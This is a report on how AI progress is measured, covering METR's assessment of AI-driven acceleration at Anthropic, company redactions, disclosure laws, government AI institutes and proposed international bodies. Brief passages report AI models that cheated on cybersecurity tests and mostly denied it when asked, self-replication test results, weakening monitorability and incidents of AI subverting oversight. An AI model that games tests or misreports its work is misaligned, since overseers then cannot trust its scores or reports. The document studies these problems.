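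Much of what the trackers produce is free to reuse. Epoch AI publishes its databases under an open licence, and METR publishes its results and analysis code. Outsiders have therefore been able to fit their own curves to METR's data, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes the series alongside other benchmarks.

METR keeps all but 34 of the 228 tasks private, because a company could train its models on published tasks and the scores would then mean little. As a result, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement and have to trust the few people who hold the tasks. Weather services can publish their readings without affecting what they measure.

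## What AI companies disclose and what outsiders may inspect, 2023 to 2026

Trend trackers can test only the models that companies let them use, and usually only once those models go on sale. By then the company's own staff may have been using them for some time. Forecasters would like to know how good the unreleased models are and how much of the companies' research AI is doing, because past trends would be a poor guide if AI sped up AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls such a speed-up a potential source of major strategic surprise. The experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely it was, and some people regard AI research tools as just another kind of software.

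### Measurements that exist only inside companies

AI companies used to publish more about how they built their models. In March 2023 OpenAI left the size and training compute of GPT-4 out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can estimate some of what is missing, but only roughly:

| Known inside the company | Why a forecaster would want it | What outsiders have instead |
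|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models | They show progress before the public sees it | Scores from release onwards |
| How the company divides its computing power | Computing power used for research today affects later models | Estimates of total capacity from chip sales and satellite images |
| How staff spend their time | It shows which parts of research still depend on people | Job titles and occasional interviews |
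| Share of research done by AI | It shows whether AI is speeding up its own development | Figures that companies choose to publish |

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A chart of released models omits such a system, even if it helps to build the next model. Anthropic also has unpublished evidence from its own tests of AI research ability, a system that monitors for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff use its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on this evidence.

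### Metrics for the automation of AI research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of metrics that would fill many of these gaps. They argue that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and say little about choosing research ideas. Benchmark scores also don't show how much faster a company works once its staff have to check and combine what AI produces. Their main proposals fall into four groups:

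| Subject | Metrics |
|---|---|
| What AI could do | Tests on AI research tasks, and controlled trials that compare AI with people |
| What AI does in practice | Staff surveys, researchers' use of time, and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions |
| Changes in the organisation | Number of researchers, distribution of computing power, capital's share of research spending, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do |
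| Whether people keep control | Reviews of how well oversight worked, and incidents in which AI systems subverted it |

A forecaster could use data on how researchers spend their time to find the remaining bottlenecks. Suppose researchers spend 40 per cent of their week writing code. If AI did all of it instantly and nothing else changed, they would finish projects at most 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, times as fast. Once coding takes up only 5 per cent of the week, better coding agents can add very little, and any large further speedup would have to come from AI that does other work, such as planning experiments or interpreting results.

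Satellite images cannot show how a company divides its computing power among different uses. A company can use the same data centre to train a new model, test research ideas, serve customers or run AI agents that do research. If it moves a large share of its computing power from serving customers to running experiments, its models may soon improve faster even if its total capacity stays the same.

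Capital's share of research spending is the portion that goes to computing and equipment rather than to people. If a company spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers, the capital share is 75 per cent. If computing rises to $9 billion while the wage bill stays the same, the share is 90 per cent. The rise could mean that AI is taking over researchers' work, or only that the company bought more chips for a larger training run. A forecaster would need to know the distribution of computing power to tell the two apart. Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because each has weaknesses that others can offset.

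They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish industry totals. But with so few leading companies, totals reveal more about each company than they would in most industries. If only two companies reported, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own. Outside organisations could start with the number of researchers and the use of computing power, which they can partly estimate from public sources.

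### What companies publish by choice

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much research their AI systems do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) concerns tasks that researchers hand to AI agents. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development concerns the company's research and development as a whole:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
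|---|---|---|
| Work included | Tasks given to agents that would take a person two to four hours | All AI research and development at the company |
| What the AI has to do | Complete the task without help | Lead the work under human supervision |
| Earlier figure | 23% in March 2026 | Under 1% in February 2026 |
| Later figure | 46% in October 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

OpenAI's higher percentage does not mean that it has automated more of its research. Suppose a researcher has 100 tasks of equal size and gives 30 to agents, which complete 15. The success rate is 50 per cent, and AI has done 15 per cent of the work. If a colleague with the same workload gives agents ten easy tasks and they complete nine, the success rate is 90 per cent, but AI has done 9 per cent of the work. Anthropic's share also depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, which the company used its own models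 to judge.

Even the trend in OpenAI's figure is hard to interpret. The rise from 23 to 46 per cent could mean that the agents improved or that researchers learned which tasks to give them. It could also understate the improvement if researchers had started giving them harder tasks. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of tasks would also alter the average.

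Controlled trials have a similar problem. In an update on its trials of AI tools for software developers, METR (2026) quotes a participant who avoided entering tasks into the trial that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because he or she feared having to do them without AI. A trial that lacks such tasks will underestimate the benefit of AI.

Companies also report how much code they write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses internal data to show that AI is speeding up the company's work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. But Kwa calculates that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone made each researcher more than twice as productive.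 Some colleagues dispute this conclusion.

Infobae later reported a much higher figure from Anthropic's October securities filing, with each engineer contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The two figures have different baselines. Nothing else suggests that research sped up more than fivefold in a single quarter, so the volume of code is a poor guide to the pace of research.

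Staff surveys try to measure productivity more directly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had made employees four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes one interpretation, that AI helped as much as if every employee could work four hours in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. It considers an effect that large very unlikely. Employees could more easily produce four times as many drafts or experiments, many of which they would not have bothered with before.

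METR (2026) regards surveys as cheap and useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex questions about quantities. It found worse problems in the survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its review, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse answer choices and wording, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but based this view on other evidence.

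### Negotiating for information

Outsiders can learn more if a company agrees to answer their questions. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study, and a METR researcher who ran the process wrote about it on Planned Obsolescence that July.

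METR had to decide what it wanted to argue about risk, then write questions whose relevance would be immediately obvious. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people cannot read, but it could not ask for a general description of how the company trained its models. The researcher's friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints. The method works for known concerns but is unlikely to uncover a problem nobody thought to ask about.

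The companies' contacts passed their answers to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received an official response. The companies could also redact anything they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. Once the group could talk to more colleagues, those colleagues raised many points the group had missed. In a related exercise, one METR employee worked inside a company for three weeks and could not tell even their own manager how it was going.

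METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to the published report's conclusions, except where noted in the text. Readers could therefore see most of the basis for those conclusions.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next study went much deeper, but readers could check less of it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews with employees. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

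The data Anthropic gave METR included measurements from two main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores of internal models, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes forecasts of a future model's results. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual data requests, but that the access still exceeded METR's expectations.

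METR took no payment. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR arranged for a colleague without that conflict to review the member's work.

The public estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how quickly scores had risen since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

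| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making almost two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95 per cent interval reflects statistical uncertainty within one analysis. The wider range, from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, shows how much the estimate depends on choices such as which models and dates to include.

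METR left open two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make a trend that includes their models a worse guide to real ability.

Access to unreleased models changed the result. According to Mowshowitz, a calculation Anthropic had published with an earlier model gave about 1.7 times, and adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. An outsider with only public models could reasonably have seen steady progress apart from a single jump when Mythos arrived.

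METR's figures have two further weaknesses. They cover well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark, and progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower. Anthropic's models now solve most of the problems in many of the benchmarks, which makes differences at the top of the scale harder to measure.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current effect, perhaps 80 per cent, but described this judgement as substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old rate, AI's share would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

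AI was not yet doing the most important research on its own. Anthropic's researchers reported early signs that this could change soon, and METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding progress back. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that members of the METR team disagreed on some points.

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers can do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, explains why. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. Let $s$ be the old yearly contribution from methods and $c$ the contribution from computing, measured so that the two add up to total progress. If total progress doubles while $c$ stays the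 same, the new contribution from methods is

$$s' = 2(s + c) - c = 2s + c$$

If methods and computing used to contribute equally to progress, methods must now improve three times as fast as before. If methods used to supply two thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimate.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. The requirement rises further as the easier discoveries run out, perhaps to about ten times as much.

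Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which is close to Cotra's estimate. This is weak confirmation because staff surveys are unreliable and small changes in the assumptions would change the estimate a lot. The calculation explains how 2 and 12 could both describe the same company at the same time. A forecaster who mistook the effect on researchers for the effect on models would overestimate the speed of progress by several times.

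### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, key intermediate measurements, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

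Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is plausible, because a rival that learned which methods had worked could save months of experiments, and the whole industry might then move faster. But the same details, which are among the hardest to publish, are the evidence that outside forecasters most need to judge whether progress is likely to continue.

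Readers therefore have to trust METR more than it would like. The public figures support some acceleration, but the effect could be much smaller than a doubling, and almost all the evidence for the 80 per cent attributed to AI is secret. METR disclosed the redactions even though it acknowledged that criticising them could affect its future access to companies. It also reported that Anthropic had cancelled a planned check on how the company divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic did so halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

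The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa reports that in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor well below two.

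According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

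Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence. A subpoena could give legislators the redacted details without making them public, but it would not help most forecasters.

Contact with evaluators can also cause disputes inside a company. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, and said the reason was not safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press reported that the researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR.

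### Legal duties to report

Companies must disclose some information by law, but much of it goes only to regulators. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

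| Law | What the company must report | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of the data used for training | The public |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including training compute and test results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Regulators |
| California | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The public, with redactions allowed |
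| California | Summaries of catastrophic risk from using models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Critical safety incidents | The same office, which must publish anonymous summaries from 2027 |
| New York | Safety framework | The public, with redactions allowed |
| New York | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | State regulators |

The laws identify the models that need the most attention by their training compute. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

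The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation that includes how much computing power went into each model, one of the most basic facts forecasters need, but the public has no right to see it. The Act also focuses on models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

California comes closer to covering internal models. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send summaries to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. But the summaries are confidential, and a company can assess that risk without reporting how fast its models are improving. When companies redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, they must describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

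The United States has less federal law in this area. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report very large training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 is officially voluntary. Neither the EU nor the two states require companies to publish the scores of unreleased models or the share of research that AI does.

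## Government AI institutes and proposals for an international body, 2021 to 2026

Disclosure laws rely on companies to produce the figures, but governments can also measure AI themselves. Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, at Anthropic, urged them to do so in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that AI kept surprising governments, even though researchers had worked on the technologies involved for more than a decade. Officials had regular figures for inflation and road traffic, but they mostly learned about AI by calling experts together when needed.

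Their proposal distinguishes measurement from monitoring. A government measures something when it gathers information that reduces its uncertainty, for example about how accurately a system recognises faces. It monitors by repeating the measurement often enough to notice changes. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that their accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. Companies update such systems all the time, so a single audit soon goes out of date.

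Governments have since carried out parts of the proposal:

| Proposal in 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test AI systems regularly | Britain's institute does so, mainly for security risks |
| Track research, computing power and investment | Private trend trackers publish most of the regular figures |
| Record cases of harm | The EU and California require companies to report serious incidents |
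| Employ people in government who understand the technology | Nine countries and the EU have specialist institutes or offices |

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, private interests would pay for measurements that suited them. This has only partly happened. AI companies choose which figures to publish about themselves, but the independent trackers depend largely on philanthropy.

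Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to test only what any customer could buy, without seeing companies' private information. Britain and the United States have gone further and now test some models before release. They learn more that way, but the results are harder to publish because they can reveal a company's plans or a model's weaknesses.

### Reports from companies to governments

By 2023 Whittlestone favoured asking companies for more information. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that AI companies voluntarily send the British government a report on each of their largest training runs, ideally with the first version arriving a month before training began. The reports would cover computing power and the number, type and location of the chips, and later versions would add the results of the company's own tests.

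A forecaster with this information could estimate a model's ability months before the company finished it. Early access to the model can't replace this information, they argue, because the government would learn nothing until training had ended.

They acknowledge that a leak could help rivals or criminals, and that a company might run fewer tests if officials could use a bad result against it. They therefore want a small, secure team and promises about how officials may use the data, perhaps including protection from liability. These safeguards would also keep most of the information from forecasters outside government.

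Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, proposed a compulsory American version. An office in the Commerce Department would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies able to respond. With 15 staff, it would cost $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. They describe it as a fire alarm, better suited to sudden jumps than to gradual progress. They also warned that the next administration might overturn President Biden's executive order, which already required some reporting, as it later did.

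In August 2026 *The Closing Window* (2026) was still calling on governments to make companies report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware.

### The British and American institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its task is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The United States set up its own institute within NIST at about the same time and later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

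The American institute may now have a third name. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. Two weeks later, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British AI Security Institute named as a partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same body.

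Britain committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for its first year.

Neither institute was set up as a regulator. The British one says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, so it depends on their cooperation to see unreleased models. In 2023 three leading companies promised the British government early access, and the institute now regularly tests models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to show that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening.

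The public saw little of this work for two years. The AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies until it published its first trends report, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### What the British trends report contains

The institute published its first public account of AI trends on 18 December 2025, a date that techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems. Staff usually ran each task ten times per model, and the charts follow the best result so far:

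| Measurement | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Length of cybersecurity task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour in mid-2025 |
| Success on cybersecurity tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
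| Success on tests of skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |

The second row uses METR's time-horizon method, but with experts' estimates of how long each task takes instead of timed attempts. The institute puts the doubling time at roughly eight months and describes this as an upper bound. That estimate can't be derived from the two figures in the table alone. Growth from ten minutes to an hour over about 28 months implies a doubling time of nearly 11 months, though it would be shorter if the starting value were below ten minutes or the final value above an hour.

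The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* calls the report a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers. Forecasters can use the report to check the private trackers, since a separate team reached similar findings with its own tasks. They cannot do much more with it because the institute mostly publishes combined results and avoids comparing particular models or developers. Outsiders therefore cannot relate a model's score to the computing power that went into the model. The institute also withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and states that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

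In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the length of cybersecurity task that models can complete was doubling every few months, faster than before, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It also found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download these Chinese models, so the gap helps to predict when a dangerous skill will become freely available. If a closed model first shows the skill in January, a downloadable one might have it between May and August.

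Test scores can also be too high. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the institute examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. If staff don't notice the cheating, the task counts as a success and the trend overstates progress.

### American testing out of public view

The US government has moved towards collecting more information and publishing less. According to Lawfare, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework in June 2026 under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The same month, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a report, based on unnamed sources, that the administration had told its testing body in the Commerce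 Department to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models.

Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and later sued. In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework and the documents naming the government's "trusted partners".

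The government refused those as well. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the government listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government withheld the records despite the September agreement.

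It is reasonable to keep some test results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals. But these records mostly concern the scheme's rules. Outsiders cannot tell which models the scheme covers or what the government measures, so they cannot ask for harmless parts of the data, such as a yearly average. If Hsiao's account is right, American officials now know more about unreleased models than they did in 2025, and independent forecasters learn less from them.

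### An international network for measurement

On 21 November 2024 ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. They were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) sets out plans to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries.

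A year later they narrowed its purpose. The UK government announced in December 2025, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names.

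The change brought the network closer to what forecasters need, but members still have no duty to share raw results. The mission statement says only that they may run joint tests and share results from their own tests "as appropriate". *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the AI Security Institute published in early 2026, still treats what evaluators should share as an open question. Members agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat a test, but openness about methods could also help people reproduce dangerous capabilities.

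Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators publish their aims and methods as fully as possible and withhold only sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons or techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the proposal. This approach would let forecasters judge how far to trust a score without seeing the test questions.

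China is the most important country outside the network. Its companies make the best downloadable models, which members can test without China's help, as Britain did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But members cannot test models that Chinese companies have not released.

### Why institutes get different scores

Joint testing shows whether institutes in different countries can reproduce one another's results. In a pilot for the founding meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general academic knowledge, its tendency to invent things instead of relying on a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. Anyone can download Llama, so the institutes did not need special access from Meta.

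Two institutes can test the same model and report different scores. Under the network's first guidance document, which members completed in 2026, evaluators should use the same settings to generate answers and the same rules to mark them. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task will report about 20 per cent. Another that allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds will report about 89 per cent.

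A model's test score also depends on the software around it, called a scaffold, which can give it tools or break a task into smaller steps. According to the British trends report, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on SWE-bench, the software repair benchmark, by almost 40 per cent over the best model with a basic scaffold. Two institutes testing the same model with different scaffolds could therefore disagree by more than a year's progress on some tests.

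Other differences are real. Members agreed that a model's safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English might answer it in Swahili. An institute that required every country to test in English would get more consistent scores but miss these failures. Members can separate these differences from the others by first running an identical test everywhere and then changing only the language.

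They have not agreed on a standard format for results. They thought report templates could help outside evaluators, but did not agree on how flexible the templates should be. A fixed template makes results easier to combine, while a flexible one suits more kinds of test.

### Proposals for a global body

Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed a much broader institution in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. The observatory would keep a database of incidents and a register of the most influential AI systems, and bring together data on spending and use. Working groups would study AI's effects on areas such as jobs and healthcare. The observatory would also offer governments model laws and publish an annual report with predictions about technologies likely to come into use within two or three years.

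Mulgan and colleagues model the observatory on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has summarised climate science for governments since 1988, but they want it to work much faster. Climate scientists can draw on observations that countries already exchange, whereas much of the important information about AI is secret, and the observatory would have no power to demand it. They hope that it would set rules for access to AI models, but the companies and their governments would have to agree.

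They also acknowledge that the UN has created many committees on digital technology with little effect, and that several competing bodies might each achieve too little. The observatory would need support from the United States, China, the EU and India, and from large companies that prefer to control the agenda. Its model laws could make that support harder to win, because a government that disliked them might also reject the data.

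The International AI Safety Report, a summary of research led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is already a narrower version of this idea. Its *Second Key Update* (2025) lists an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse any policy. Shorter updates between the main reports partly answer the objection that an annual report is too slow.

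The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals and summarise existing research each year. Its broad membership could give its conclusions more weight with countries outside the network of institutes. But its task is to assess evidence, and it has no right to inspect models or company records, so it can do little to supply the measurements that forecasters lack.

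Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. If the overseers had a right to test models, they could produce the common measurements that no existing body provides. A year is very little time to set this up, given that the WMO's members took four years to plan the World Weather Watch after approving the idea. Governments might also agree on general principles and leave out the testing.

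Britain is pursuing a separate agreement through the G20. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants one in 2027. He was responding to a letter from the AI Security Institute, which told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of faster development as a result. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that he read the letter to a parliamentary committee, and the government also published it. Whittlestone and Clark had worried that a measurement body might fail to reach the people who make decisions, but in this case the institute reached the prime minister.

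Six countries and ten companies have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the signatories on 9 November 2026 included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The text sets no deadlines and commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate". Alerts could help companies fix a shared weakness quickly, but they are less useful for forecasting, because the number of incidents depends on how many people use AI and how carefully companies look for problems, as well as on what the systems can do.

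### Publicly funded benchmarks

A government could improve the measurements without an international treaty by paying for better tests. An earlier example is MNIST, NIST's collection of handwritten digits, which became a standard way to gauge progress in AI, according to CSET's *Upgrading AI Measurement for the 21st Century*.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why such tests wear out. They express how well question $j$ distinguishes between leading models as

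$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c)(1 - z_j)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the difficulty of the question, $c$ the ability of the best models and $z_j$ the extent to which developers or models have already become familiar with it, from 0 to 1. The function $\phi$ is largest when difficulty and ability are equal, so a question loses value as models outgrow it. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within 18 months of its release. Replacements cost more each time, because fewer and fewer people can write questions that are hard enough.

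The two argue that private organisations will spend too little on this work because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose that spending $I$ million dollars on a benchmark brings society benefits worth $8\sqrt{I}$ million dollars. Society's net gain is largest when spending is $16 million, and that gain is also $16 million. An organisation that captures a quarter of the benefit would maximise its own gain by spending only $1 million, which would reduce society's net gain to $7 million.

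Esposito and Zhang recommend public or quasi-public funding, independent management and a protected pool of questions. The managers would publish their procedures but keep the questions secret. METR similarly withholds most of its tasks.

The economic argument is sound, but it does not measure the shortfall. Philanthropy already pays for some of the work, and AI companies fund benchmarks for their own reasons. The evidence on the cost of experts comes from micro1, a company that supplies them and would gain from higher demand. Public bodies can also be slow to hire and buy, which is a problem if a new benchmark is useful for only a year or two.

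Government ownership creates a further risk. A government may be reluctant to publish a poor score for one of its own companies, or it could stop publishing altogether, as the United States reportedly did in June 2026. Independent managers with a legal duty to publish scores on a fixed schedule would reduce that risk, but they would still need companies' permission to test models before release.

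## Which lessons from weather carry over to forecasting AI

Weather services share six kinds of work, and AI progress forecasting has some counterpart to each:

| Function | Weather forecasting | AI progress forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Nearly every country runs stations to common standards, and satellites cover most of the gaps | Trend trackers and government AI institutes test the models that companies let them use |
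| Exchanging | WMO members must share core data freely, in standard codes, within hours | Trackers publish what they can, but nobody has a general duty to share results |
| Processing | Centres combine all observations into an analysis, and old ones into a reanalysis | Capability indices put scores from many benchmarks on one scale |
| Verifying | Centres score every forecast by the same rules and publish the results side by side | Researchers score a few dozen questions, often years after asking them |
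| Joint research | ECMWF's scientists test ideas on the system that makes the daily forecasts | Institutes run occasional joint tests, and small teams build forecasting models separately |
| Funding | Governments pay most of a bill of roughly $10 billion a year | Philanthropists pay for most trackers, and governments for the institutes |

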